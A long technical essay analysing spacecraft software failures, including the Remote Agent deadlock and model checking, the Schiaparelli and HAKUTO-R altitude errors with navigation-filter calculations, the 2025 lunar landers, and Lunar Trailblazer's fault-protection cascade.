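- If a locked condition breaks, the program eventually stops every task that relies on it. In temporal logic this is G (broken → F informed), where F means "now or at some later step".

The work uncovered five errors. One violated the property about locks, because a task that the daemon interrupted just before releasing a lock would end with the lock still in place. Three violated the property about broken conditions. The fifth only made the program run some code twice, so the paper's summary slightly overstates the result by counting all five as concurrency errors (errors in how threads interact). The programmers said that testing would probably not have found the five errors.

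In one of the errors, an event arrived after the daemon had checked for new events but before it began to wait. The deadlock followed the same pattern, an unprotected gap between a check and a wait. The researchers recommended protecting the gap in the daemon with a critical section, but the thread that failed in flight belonged to another part of the executive, which programmers wrote after the study had ended. The study was a trial of the method, and its team had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the rest of the program. Searching the later code for the same pattern might have been enough to find the fault, since the researchers recognised the pattern quickly when they saw that code in 1999.

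In 1997, the researchers took about 12 person-weeks to reduce about 3,000 lines of Remote Agent's Lisp code to a 500-line model in Promela, SPIN's language. The verification took about one week. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

After the deadlock in flight, the same group at Ames ran what it called a clean-room experiment to see whether its tools could have caught the error. The Remote Agent team gave the group the executive's code without saying where the fault was. On Friday, 21 May, some of the researchers began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. They passed these to colleagues on Saturday without revealing what they suspected. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool the group had developed since the first study, translated it into Promela, and SPIN found the same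 deadlock.

The exercise was only partly blind. The group had heard that the failure involved signals exchanged between a planner process and an executive process, and members of both teams noticed the resemblance to the 1997 error. People had also narrowed the search to 700 lines of code before running SPIN. The experiment is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion over a weekend, but weaker evidence that it would have found the fault in the whole program unaided.

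### What 3,000 failure-free runs can prove

Nicola Muscettola, a computer scientist on the team, told McHale that Remote Agent had run about 3,000 times on Earth without this fault. A standard calculation shows how much reassurance such a record can give. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

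(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be less than 5 percent. For 3,000 runs, the bound is 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 runs.

The test counts in the validation report are consistent with the figure of 3,000, though the report does not give that figure itself. The team ran 269 planner tests on workstations and more than 300 tests on its simplest testbeds, and repeated both sets for six software releases. With the 32 runs on more realistic testbeds, the total is at least 3,446. But 1,614 of these were workstation tests, which ran only the planner and could not have revealed a deadlock in the executive. The bound depends heavily on which of the other runs resemble the flight.

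| Runs without this deadlock | Number | 95% upper bound per run |
|---|---|---|
| Muscettola's figure | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Simplest testbeds, six releases | 1,800 | 0.17% |
| Testbeds with a flight processor and the mission's own simulators | 32 | 9% |
| Those among them with spare flight hardware attached | 22 | 13% |

Even these bounds are optimistic, because repeated tests on successive releases are not independent runs of a single program. The runs also differed in length. Havelund and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system-level testing without the error, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/300, or 1 percent per hour. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock in the 20 hours between the start of the experiment and the discovery of the problem would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent, so the hours of testing did not rule out a deadlock on the first day.

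The larger problem is that the calculation assumes a run is as likely to fail in testing as in flight. A race condition depends on timing, which varies with the computer and whatever else is running on it. Suppose that on a testbed B always replies 5 milliseconds after A's signal, and A always starts waiting within 1 millisecond. B's reply then never falls in the gap before A starts waiting, so a million runs would be no more informative than one. In flight, if another task delays A by 5 milliseconds at the wrong moment, the deadlock can happen on the first run.

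Timing could differ for several reasons. The simplest testbeds used simulators that could skip over idle time, and some had a faster processor. To suit the flight software, the engineers had also changed how Lisp switched between threads, replacing a frequent wake-up call with a less frequent one. None of the accounts attributes the deadlock to a particular difference.

The planner's tests had a similar weakness that was easier to correct. They assumed that the craft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but real turns could take over an hour, in which case the planner might not find a plan in time. Late in the project, the engineers worked out 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests at or around them. Knowing where the program's behaviour changed was more useful than a large number of runs, because these tests exposed two more faults while covering few of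 the two-day scenario's 172,800 possible starting seconds.

Better simulation can reduce the timing mismatch. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes an environment for running finished flight code under real-world imperfections such as unpredictable scheduling and unreliable radio links. Such a simulation still tests only a sample of the possible orders of events, so it can miss a very small gap.

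After the deadlock, the engineers wrote a repair, but the Deep Space 1 project declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. Experience on the testbeds also influenced the decision. According to Nayak and colleagues, it led the team to think the fault very unlikely to recur in six hours. But testing had already missed the fault once, and one failure in about 20 hours of flight suggests roughly a one-in-four chance of another in six hours, though an estimate from a single event is very rough. The decision was still defensible because a deadlock would probably have been harmless, the team had a contingency procedure, and a hasty repair could have introduced a worse fault.

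### What model checking can and cannot reach

A model checker proves properties of a model, which may differ from the program. The 1997 model left out most of the code, and the researchers had no proof that it preserved every error. In the clean-room experiment, they made the event counter return to 0 after 2, because a counter that rises forever has infinitely many states. With this shortcut, three events between two checks would bring the counter back to its earlier value and look like no events at all. They later built a tool that replaces the counter with true-or-false statements, such as "the stored value equals the counter", and automatically checks that the simplified program allows everything the original could do. An engineer still has to choose useful statements.

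The number of states also grows very quickly as processes are added. Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* gives the upper limit as Nᴷ for K processes with N states each, so two threads with eight states each have at most 64 combinations, and ten such threads have at most about a billion. SPIN saves work by skipping orders of events that make no difference to the result. Other tools represent whole sets of states as formulas, and Pecheur reports that they can handle 10⁵⁰ states or more, though not in every case. He considers modelling the hard part of the job. He also warns that a correct reasoning engine with a correct model of the spacecraft can still fail to recognise a fault, so checking the two separately is not enough.

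Large trained networks mostly cannot be checked this way. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 different values, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Formulas that cover many states at once help less here, because nobody can write an exact formula for "this picture shows a crater". Pecheur's slides list learning systems among the open problems, and a later section covers more recent methods for verifying small trained controllers. Engineers can still model the software around a network and let the network's output take any value at each step. That could expose a deadlock between a learned detector and the thread that uses its results, but it would not show whether the detector was right.

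*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), a proposal for small satellites, combines model checking with monitoring. A model checker tests whether the safety rules are consistent, and a monitor then checks the AI's decisions against those rules in orbit. The paper presents such monitoring as a complement to model checking, for systems too complex to verify fully before launch. Because a monitor checks only the current run, it might detect a deadlock but could not show in advance that one was possible.

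Model checking is now an established method for software that exchanges messages, and its tools are better than they were in 1997. JPL used SPIN on critical parts of the Curiosity rover's software, sometimes using models that another tool had extracted directly from the C code. *Formal Verification of a Generic Algorithm for TDM Communication Over Inter Satellite* (2025) applies formal verification to an algorithm for satellites that take turns exchanging data, and cites research on how well different model-checking algorithms scale for a satellite's operating modes.

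*Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (2026) deals most directly with lost and stale information. Its tool, Tofu, finds the message channels in a SPIN model and automatically adds processes that drop or replay messages. SPIN then searches for a sequence of these faults that violates a property. Applied to a model of the link between the flight software and Remote Agent, this method could have tested the loss of the ion engine's status message at every possible moment. An engineer would still have had to write that model and specify how soon the estimate should recover.

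## Schiaparelli, 2016, and HAKUTO-R, 2023: landers that misjudged their altitude

Remote Agent lost a message without harm because Deep Space 1 was cruising and had time to spare. A lander in its last minutes does not, and it depends above all on its altitude, which determines when the software drops the parachute and stops the engines. Two landers, both running conventional software, crashed because the software had the wrong altitude, although their altitude sensors were working. In April 2023, the software of HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a Moon lander from the Japanese company ispace, rejected true altitude readings, and the craft ran out of fuel about 5 km above the surface. In October 2016, the software of Schiaparelli, a Mars lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to test landing technology, accepted a false altitude and stopped the engines about 3.7 km above the ground.

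### The rim of Atlas crater

HAKUTO-R began its descent from about 100 km at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April 2023 and was due to land in Atlas crater at about 1:43. It used an inertial measurement unit to continuously estimate its altitude and a laser rangefinder to measure its distance to the ground. According to a SpaceNews report on a company briefing, the two figures had converged before the lander reached the crater. As it crossed the rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 km, and the measured altitude rose by the same amount.

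In ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the company explained what probably happened next. The software found a larger gap than expected between the measured and estimated altitudes, attributed it to a faulty sensor, and blocked the rangefinder's readings from then on. The lander completed its braking as planned. It was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second when its estimated altitude reached zero, about 5 km too early. It continued down at that speed until the fuel ran out, and then fell. SpaceNews gives an impact speed of more than 100 metres per second, which fits a fall of 5 km in lunar gravity (1.62 metres per second squared):

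impact speed = √(2 × 1.62 × 5,000) ≈ 127 metres per second

The rim accounts for only about 3 km of the 5 km error, and ispace did not explain the rest in its statement. Drift in the inertial estimate may have contributed.

The company's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said it had included the filter to make the control system more robust against a failed sensor. That was a reasonable concern, since the rangefinder on ispace's next lander malfunctioned.

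### One second of saturation

Schiaparelli's software calculated the craft's attitude by adding up readings from gyroscopes, which measure rotation rate. A gyroscope saturates when the rotation exceeds the highest rate it can measure. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) gives this limit as about 187.5 degrees per second for Schiaparelli.

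The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km per hour, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports, and the craft began to rock about 2.5 times a second. One gyroscope saturated about a second later, and the inertial unit raised a flag to signal this. The team believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds. In the flight data, the saturation lasted about a second, and throughout that time the software assumed a steady turn at the maximum rate:

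187.5 degrees per second × 1 second ≈ 188 degrees

The real craft was swinging back and forth, so it turned much less overall. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public report of the inquiry chaired by ESA's Inspector General, puts the attitude error at about 165 degrees, so the software's estimate had the craft almost upside down. If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, it would have added less than 3 degrees of error, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

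The error did no damage until the radar came on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software converted this into altitude:

altitude = distance × cos(angle between the beam and the vertical)

Suppose the radar measured 4 km with the craft hanging straight down. The correct angle is zero, its cosine is 1, and the altitude is 4 km. With an incorrect angle of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97 and the calculated altitude is −3.9 km, which is below the surface of Mars. The inquiry's timeline shows that the software acted quickly on such a figure.

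| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute; a gyroscope saturates about a second later |
| 14:46:03 | The heat shield drops off on a timer |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and measures correct distances |
| 14:46:46 | Radar and inertial figures have disagreed for more than 5 seconds; the software uses the radar anyway |
| 14:46:49 | The craft releases its back shell and parachute |
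| 14:46:51 | The landing engines start |
| 14:46:54 | The engines stop at about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | The craft hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

The plan was to release the parachute between 1.2 and 0.6 km and then run the engines for 29 seconds, according to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*. The software was to stop the engines once the craft's energy per kilogram fell below a set limit. This energy is g × h + v²/2, where g is gravity, h is height and v is speed. At −3.9 km on Mars, the first term is about −14,400 joules. Even a speed of 100 metres per second adds only 5,000, so the total was below the limit from the start. The engines still ran for 3 seconds because the thruster logic did not allow an earlier stop.

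The software had detected the disagreement between the radar and the inertial data. The designers had assumed that any such disagreement would come from a radar fault, and had not considered that the attitude estimate might be wrong. But they knew the craft could not land without radar, so they programmed the software to use the radar data after 5 seconds regardless.

### How a navigation filter screens readings

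Like Ingenuity's software, a typical navigation filter corrects its estimate by a fraction K of the difference between a measurement and its prediction. Many filters first test whether the difference is too large to be credible. Carpenter and D’Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, give the test in three steps:

r = y − h(x)

W = HPHᵀ + R

m² = rᵀW⁻¹r

- y is the measurement, and h(x) is the value that the filter predicts from its state estimate x.
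- r is the difference between them, which engineers call the innovation.
- P is the filter's own figure for the uncertainty of its estimate, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise.
- H describes how the predicted measurement changes when the state changes.
- W is the variance that the filter expects r to have.

These are vectors and matrices, because a filter tracks many quantities at once. For a single altitude reading in a filter that tracks only altitude, H is 1 and the test becomes:

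m² = (measured altitude − predicted altitude)² / (P + R)

The filter rejects the reading if m² exceeds a threshold. If the errors are normally distributed, m² follows a chi-squared distribution, so an engineer can set the threshold to reject a chosen fraction of good readings. A threshold of 9, or three standard deviations, rejects about 3 good readings in 1,000.

Screening also helps keep the filter's approximations valid. An extended Kalman filter treats curved relationships as straight lines near the current estimate, and a very large correction would go beyond the region where that approximation works. Carpenter and D'Souza therefore call screening essential for such filters, though unnecessary for a purely linear one.

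The test assumes that P is honest. If the estimate is much worse than P indicates, the filter will reject good readings.

### How one jump locks out every later reading

The following numbers are illustrative, because ispace's statement gives neither the filter's formula nor its threshold. A lander descends at a steady 50 metres per second and measures its altitude once a second. P is 2,500 square metres, a standard deviation of 50 metres. R is 10,000 square metres, a standard deviation of 100 metres, which covers sensor noise and small hills. W, the sum of the two, is 12,500 square metres. With a threshold of 9, the filter accepts differences of up to 3 × √12,500, or about 335 metres. An ordinary difference of 100 metres gives an m² of 0.8, well below the threshold.

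Each accepted reading reduces P to 2,000, and uncertainty about the lander's motion over the next second raises it back to 2,500. If the filter rejects the readings, P keeps rising by 500 a second. The lander then crosses a rim at an estimated 9,000 metres, and the ground drops by 3,000 metres.

| Time after the rim | Measured altitude | Estimated altitude | W | m² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
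| 0 s | 12,000 m | 9,000 m | 12,500 | 720 | Rejected |
| 1 s | 11,950 m | 8,950 m | 13,000 | 692 | Rejected |
| 60 s | 9,000 m | 6,000 m | 42,500 | 212 | Rejected |
| 180 s | 3,000 m | 0 m | 102,500 | 88 | Rejected |

The difference remains at 3,000 metres because the filter corrects its estimate only with readings it accepts, and it rejects each new reading for being too far from the uncorrected estimate. As P rises, the filter accepts larger differences, but W would have to reach 1,000,000 before it accepted one of 3,000 metres. That would take almost 33 minutes, and this lander's estimated altitude reaches zero after three minutes.

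Without the screening test, the filter would have recovered quickly. K is P/(P + R), or 0.2, so each reading would have removed a fifth of the remaining error, leaving about 320 metres after ten readings. But a broken rangefinder could then have made a correct estimate wrong just as quickly.

### When to doubt the estimate

A good reading fails the test about 3 times in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten good readings in a row will fail is less than 1 in 10²⁵. After ten rejections in a row, either the sensor is faulty or one of the filter's assumptions is wrong. The test cannot show which, because r is the difference between two values and either could be wrong.

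Other evidence can help. In the example, the rejected readings fell by 50 metres every second, just as the inertial sensors predicted. A rangefinder that was stuck or producing noise would be very unlikely to do this. A map would also have shown the lander about to cross a 3 km drop. A requirement based on this evidence could be:

"If ten altitude readings in a row fail the screening test, while the rangefinder passes its self-test and the readings change at the rate the inertial sensors predict, the navigation software shall within one second mark its altitude estimate as suspect and increase the estimate's uncertainty until the readings pass."

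In the example, raising the standard deviation of the estimate to 3,000 metres makes m² about 1. The next reading then passes, and a K of 0.999 corrects the estimate to within a few metres.

The individual tools for this are established practice. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends a command to override the screening test, a way to reset the filter's uncertainty without changing the estimate, and a backup trajectory that measurements never alter. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a three-way setting for each type of measurement: apply the test, always reject, or always accept. These tools are mainly for operators, but in the last minutes of a landing the software has to determine when to use them without human input.

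The proposed rule would not detect a constant rangefinder error of 3 km, because the readings would still fall at the right rate and the software would accept them. A terrain map or a second kind of sensor could expose the error.

Researchers are also looking for statistical ways to tell a bad model from a bad sensor. *Co-State Based Data Fusion and Risk Aware Filtering for Spacecraft Navigation* (2026) applies one to recorded data from two lunar descents, one failed and one successful. In addition to the usual innovation (the difference between measured and predicted values), the method calculates how strongly the measurements conflict with the assumed laws of motion. The paper reports early warnings in the failed descent and attributes them to an internal modelling error. Two descents, analysed after the fact, are too few to show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

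### The same rule on Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli's software already had a crude rule for handling persistent disagreement, and that rule led to the crash. After 5 seconds, the software accepted the radar data without any evidence that the resulting altitude was right.

The condition about matching rates would probably have excluded this negative altitude. As the craft descended, the measured distance shrank, so the calculated altitude rose, for example from −3.9 to −3.8 km. If the inertial estimate still showed a descent, the two rates had opposite signs. But excluding the altitude would not have saved the craft, because it would still have had no usable altitude. The software also needed to check the attitude and have another way to land if that check failed.

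Tolker-Nielsen's report recommends five plausibility checks for future landers. Applying them to both crashes shows that none would have been enough for HAKUTO-R.

| Check | Schiaparelli | HAKUTO-R Mission 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The attitude must be physically possible | Exposes the error, since a craft under a parachute does not hang upside down | No help, because the attitude was right |
| Altitude cannot be negative | Exposes the error before the parachute release | No help until the estimate passes zero |
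| Downward acceleration cannot exceed gravity | Probably exposes the error, since a reversed attitude turns an upward pull into a downward one | No help |
| Altitude cannot change by kilometres in a second | Exposes the error | Rejects the true readings at the rim |
| Altitude or acceleration must roughly match the planned timeline | Exposes the error, since the parachute release came about 45 seconds early | No help, because the estimate followed the plan |

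The fourth check is essentially the one that led to the loss of HAKUTO-R. When a craft crosses a cliff, its height above the ground can jump by 3 km, although its height above a fixed reference level cannot. Engineers should therefore apply the check to height above the reference level, using a terrain map to convert the rangefinder's readings.

The requirement then needs a second part: "The software shall not release the parachute or stop the engines on the basis of an altitude that is suspect or fails a plausibility check. If the doubt lasts more than five seconds, the software shall switch to a specified backup method of landing." The backup is essential because a falling craft cannot wait indefinitely. The Schiaparelli inquiry suggested using the radar to work out the craft's tilt from the vertical, and thought that a landing might have been possible even after the saturation. A simpler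 but less accurate backup would be to release the parachute at the planned time.

The first part matters more for HAKUTO-R. Its engines kept running when its estimated altitude reached zero, so a ban on stopping them would have changed nothing. The software had to correct the estimate while the lander still had enough fuel to land.

Each added check can also reject good data, as HAKUTO-R's filter did, though it was itself a safety measure. Such checks therefore need tests to confirm that they accept unusual but true readings.

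### Why simulation missed both errors

The company had planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a lava plain with few craters, but changed the site after the critical design review (the approval of a project's detailed design) in February 2021. ispace says the change affected its verification and validation plans, and that its many simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. Mehta's lunar exploration newsletter, *Moon Monday #129*, reports from the company's briefing that ispace chose the final target only a month before the launch in December 2022. The earlier simulations had used real terrain data for Lacus Somniorum.

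Ujiie said ispace moved the landing site so that the company and its customers would benefit more from the mission. Draper, an American engineering company, developed the landing software, but Ujiie accepted blame on ispace's behalf and linked the failure to the requirements ispace had set. The filter worked as its designers intended, but the requirements did not suit terrain with a crater, so this was a failure of validation.

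ESA's team relied on one simulator to verify Schiaparelli's landing as a whole. It used Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the landing many times with randomly varied conditions. Its parachute model omitted the parachute's sideways motion as it opened and the rapid changes in its area at supersonic speed. The inquiry found that the changes in area alone could explain the lander's high rotation rates. After the crash, NASA's more detailed model produced a significant number of cases in which the gyroscope saturated.

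Some rates in ESA's own simulations exceeded 150 degrees per second, which was a warning because saturation was only 25 percent above that figure. Nobody explored how much worse the rates could get if several conditions were bad at once. The team did not expect saturation, so it wrote no requirement for how the system should handle it.

Schiaparelli's hardware tests did not catch the problem. The team had a test bench with an engineering model of the inertial unit, but used the unit only to check its wiring and whether its signals had the correct sign. The bench could not feed it simulated motion. Nobody recorded how long the saturation flag lasted when the unit arrived from its supplier, and nobody later tested how the unit behaved when saturated. The inquiry also describes a constant shortage of money and pressure to meet a launch window that opens only every 26 months.

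The software also gave the rotation rate the wrong sign during saturation, because the programmers had faithfully implemented an incomplete requirement. Tests after the flight showed that this made no difference, since a large error in either direction was enough to destroy the craft. A successful landing would have been poor evidence that the design was sound because, as Tolker-Nielsen notes, the other weaknesses would probably have gone undiscovered if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

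### Choosing terrain and dispersions

Terrain tests should cover the whole approach path, because the altimeter starts measuring long before the lander reaches its target. They should also cover the ground on both sides, as far out as the craft might stray. The crater rim on HAKUTO-R's approach would have triggered the filter even if the landing site inside the crater had been perfectly flat.

Within that area, engineers should choose terrain that tests the points where the software's behaviour changes. The filter in the example accepts jumps of up to 335 metres, so useful tests would include drops of 300, 350 and 3,000 metres at several altitudes. They would also include rises of the same sizes, which would leave the lander closer to the ground than its estimate showed. Each test should measure how long the estimate takes to recover. Other tests should use flat ground and a faulty rangefinder,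 because a filter that recovers from every cliff may also accept readings from a broken sensor.

Changing the landing site makes the old terrain tests largely irrelevant, so the project needs a rule: "After any change of landing site, the developer shall repeat the landing simulations with the terrain under the entire new approach path before approving the launch." Such a rule could delay a launch, and a company paid to deliver payloads may be reluctant to accept it. But ispace kept its schedule after changing the landing site, and its lander crashed.

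Random dispersions are useful for estimating typical performance, but they seldom combine several extremes. Suppose saturation requires three independent conditions each to be in its worst 5 percent. The chance in any one run is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so 1,000 runs have about a 12 percent chance of including at least one such case. An engineer who sets all three conditions to their extremes will find the problem on the first run.

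Tolker-Nielsen's report recommends roughly this approach. Engineers would vary each condition separately to find those with the largest effect on rotation, find the worst value of each that could occur in flight, and then simulate those worst values together. They would also look for important conditions missing from the model, because random runs cannot reveal an effect that the model leaves out. If the physics is too complex to model well, the report suggests applying a simple oscillating force to the parachute line and varying its strength and direction.

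Some tests should assume a failure even if every model rules it out. For Schiaparelli, a simulation could have forced the gyroscope to report saturation for one second and checked whether the craft still landed. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, which runs real flight hardware against a simulated spacecraft, engineers could also have put the inertial unit on a turntable, briefly spun it above its limit, and passed its actual output to the landing software. This would have revealed how long the saturation flag lasted without requiring them to understand how supersonic parachutes behave.

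### Lunar landings in 2025

Two commercial lunar landings failed in 2025, and the published causes of both include problems with altitude sensing. Both landers came down too fast, whereas Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R had stopped or slowed down too high above the surface.

Athena, built by the American company Intuitive Machines, reached the surface near the Moon's south pole on 6 March but did not land upright. The chief executive, Steve Altemus, gave three causes on an earnings call, as reported in Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025). The first was a sensing fault, in which interference caused noise and distortion that prevented the laser altimeter from taking accurate readings. The second was the difficult terrain, long shadows and dim light. The third was a processing fault in the tuning of the crater-recognition software. According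 to Aerospace America, Athena hit the ground at 10 to 13 metres per second while its software estimated its altitude at about 400 metres.

The noise did not surprise the team during the descent. They hoped it would change as Athena came lower, and decided to proceed because waiting would have moved the landing site beyond the onboard crater maps. The company plans a much larger map library for its next lander, which should make it easier to postpone a landing.

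The other lander was RESILIENCE, ispace's second, which crashed on 6 June. ispace (2025) attributed the crash to the rangefinder hardware and ruled out the guidance software. Its investigators found no installation error and thought the unit had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. The rangefinder was a different model from the one on HAKUTO-R Mission 1, which the supplier had discontinued (Mehta, 2025). It gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile up (Sookdeo, 2025).

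By then the lander had too little room to brake. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* gives its last reported height as 193 metres and its speed as 42 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it would have needed a net deceleration of 42²/(2 × 193), or about 4.6 metres per second squared, nearly three times lunar gravity.

Company officials said their software corrections after Mission 1 had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). The flight can hardly have tested them fully, because the software received valid altitude readings only in about the last 800 metres. Even if the software met all its requirements, the sensor fault raises the question of whether those requirements were sufficient. Engineers can specify the height by which the first valid reading must arrive and what the lander should do if it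 doesn't, such as brake early using the inertial estimate or return to orbit while it still has the fuel.

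## Lunar Trailblazer, 2025: fault protection that acted on false information

The rocket that launched Athena also carried Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA satellite meant to map the Moon's water from orbit. It did not have to land, so if something went wrong, its software only had to keep the battery charged and the radio ready for commands until people on Earth could help. Instead, its fault protection reacted to dangers that did not exist, and its safe mode turned the solar arrays away from the Sun.

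Lockheed Martin Space built Lunar Trailblazer, JPL managed the project, and Caltech led the science and ran mission operations. According to JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* (2025), the spacecraft's rocket lifted off at 7:16 p.m. Eastern time on 26 February 2025. The spacecraft separated about 48 minutes later, and operators made contact at 8:13 p.m. They lost contact the next day, and NASA ended the mission on 31 July after months of listening for a signal.

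A NASA review board finished its investigation that August, but the findings became public only in February 2026. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) described the board's report, which NASA had released under a Freedom of Information Act request. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the loss to the misdirected arrays combined with many mistaken actions by the fault protection. The software was conventional, consisting of a commercial package and stored lists of commands, called sequences, which carried out much of the fault protection.

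### From separation to the last signal

The board listed the faults in order and explained most of them. This table combines a few of the board's entries and separates direct causes from effects.

| Event | Explanation | Direct cause or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage alarm | Alarm limit too low; the voltage was safe | Direct cause |
| Computer reboots and the signal disappears for about 12 minutes | Suspected reset of the power unit, which cut off the radio | Direct cause (the reset); the recorded "radio fault" was an effect |
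| Team finds the arrays pointing away from the Sun | Sign error in the values that safe mode used | Direct cause |
| Second overvoltage alarm | Same low limit | Repeat |
| Computer reboots again | Two sequences commanded the arrays at once | Direct cause |
| Some software tasks stall | Overloaded processor | Unclear |
| Third overvoltage alarm | Same low limit | Repeat |
| Control errors | Power reset after an overvoltage alarm | Effect |
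| Fourth overvoltage alarm | Same low limit | Repeat |
| Errors in requests for data from the power unit | Not explained | Probably an effect of the faulty data link |
| Temperature alarms for an instrument | Alarm limits on the ground probably wrong | False alarm |
| Signal disappears | Suspected power reset, which cut off the radio | Effect |
| Radio returns in the wrong configuration | Radio software out of step with the radio after the reset | Effect of the reset, but a direct cause of the loss |
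| Signal disappears for good | Battery too low | Effect of the array error |

The signal disappeared at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 27 February, roughly eleven and a half hours after separation. For about four hours after that, operators could detect the radio's carrier, a signal without data, but could not command the spacecraft or read its condition.

### Arrays that turned the wrong way

Lockheed Martin's own review team identified five direct causes, and NASA's board accepted them all. One of them, an error about which direction of rotation counts as positive, drained the battery.

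Each solar array turned on a gimbal, a motor-driven joint. Engineers define positive rotation with the right-hand rule: if the thumb of the right hand points along the axis, the fingers curl in the positive direction. The definition in the software had each axis pointing away from the craft when it should have pointed into it. A positive angle therefore meant counterclockwise in the software and clockwise in the gimbal's specification. If an array needed to turn by an angle θ to face the Sun, it turned by −θ:

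pointing error = θ − (−θ) = 2θ

A solar array's power is roughly proportional to the cosine of its angle from the Sun, and falls to zero at 90 degrees. If the array needed to turn 10 degrees and turned the wrong way, it would end up 20 degrees off and lose about 6 percent of its power. If it needed to turn between 45 and 135 degrees, the same mistake would leave it edge-on to the Sun or facing away, and it would produce no power. A 90-degree turn in the wrong direction gives an error of 180 degrees, the figure NPR reports.

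The faulty values were in the sequence that safe mode used to point the solar arrays, so the craft turned away from the Sun whenever it entered safe mode. The board found the same mistaken definition on Janus, a cancelled Lockheed Martin mission whose design was supposed to reduce the risks for Lunar Trailblazer.

### Alarms, resets and the radio

The second direct cause was the overvoltage limit. An overvoltage alarm protects equipment by comparing a measured voltage with a limit, which has to fall within a certain range:

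highest normal voltage + measurement error < limit < lowest harmful voltage − measurement error

In a hypothetical case, the voltage normally goes up to 34 volts, damage begins at 40, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.5. The limit must then be between 34.5 and 39.5 volts. With a limit of 32 volts, a healthy power unit would trigger the alarm. Lunar Trailblazer's limit was also too low, and its alarm went off four times without a real overvoltage. The response could reset the power unit, which disrupted equipment that had been working.

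The response to an overvoltage was also supposed to stop the safe mode sequence before taking over. Its abort command was incompatible with the flight software, so the safe mode sequence kept running. The two then sent conflicting commands to the arrays, and the computer rebooted. NASA's board criticised the design for giving two parallel systems authority over the craft in an emergency. A suitable requirement would be "Only one sequence at a time shall command the arrays, and a sequence that replaces another shall first confirm that the other has stopped." Remote Agent's executive had locks for a similar purpose 26 years earlier.

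Other power resets stemmed from an unreliable connection between the computer and the power unit. The fault protection's response to errors on this connection led to spontaneous resets, each of which opened all the power switches, including the radio's. Engineers had filed four problem reports on such resets before launch, and two of the problems recurred in flight. They had never found the root cause and had tried to manage the symptoms with more fault protection. The project's power expert considered the commercial power unit a poor match for the mission, but there was no time to replace it.

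The spacecraft also reached a limit on reboots. Designers set such limits to stop a computer with a lasting fault from restarting forever. But a simple counter treats every reboot as evidence of a serious fault, and on Lunar Trailblazer the fault protection was itself causing reboots. The software could have counted reboots that followed a confirmed hardware fault separately from those that followed an unconfirmed alarm.

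The board added the misconfigured radio to these five causes. When the power unit reset, the radio lost power, but the software did not update its record of the radio's state. This stale information resembles Remote Agent's wrong record of the ion engine's state. The repair is similar too: "After any power reset, the software shall read the radio's actual settings and restore a configuration that accepts commands from Earth."

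### How the faults combined

The team on Earth noticed that the arrays were pointing the wrong way and corrected them, but did not change the settings in permanent memory, so each reset brought back the wrong direction. The low overvoltage limit kept causing resets, the battery kept draining, and then a reset left the radio unable to receive commands. During the four hours when the team could detect only the carrier signal, they had commands ready to turn the arrays, correct safe mode and raise the alarm limits. The radio came up in the right configuration on its third attempt, but within five minutes the battery was too low to run it.

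NASA's board concluded that "any single anomaly could have been recoverable given enough time," but that the combination was too much. This conclusion applies only to a fault occurring alone, so it does not imply that removing any one of the faults would have saved the mission. Some clearly mattered more than others.

| Fault removed | Likely result with the others still present |
|---|---|
| Wrong array direction | The battery keeps charging between resets, and the team has much more time |
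| Low overvoltage limit | Fewer resets, so the correction to the arrays probably lasts longer |
| Conflicting array commands | One reboot fewer, which is probably not enough |
| Misconfigured radio | The team can use the four hours to send its corrections, if the battery lasts |

People on the ground were also short of information. To save effort, the project had left out some of the usual telemetry, including a counter that shows how many commands the craft has accepted. Some data took days to reach the people analysing the failure. The project had no formal anomaly response team, and the specialists on call were not in the room at 4:30 a.m. According to the board, a power specialist who looked at the battery's charge between separation and the loss of signal would have seen a serious warning.

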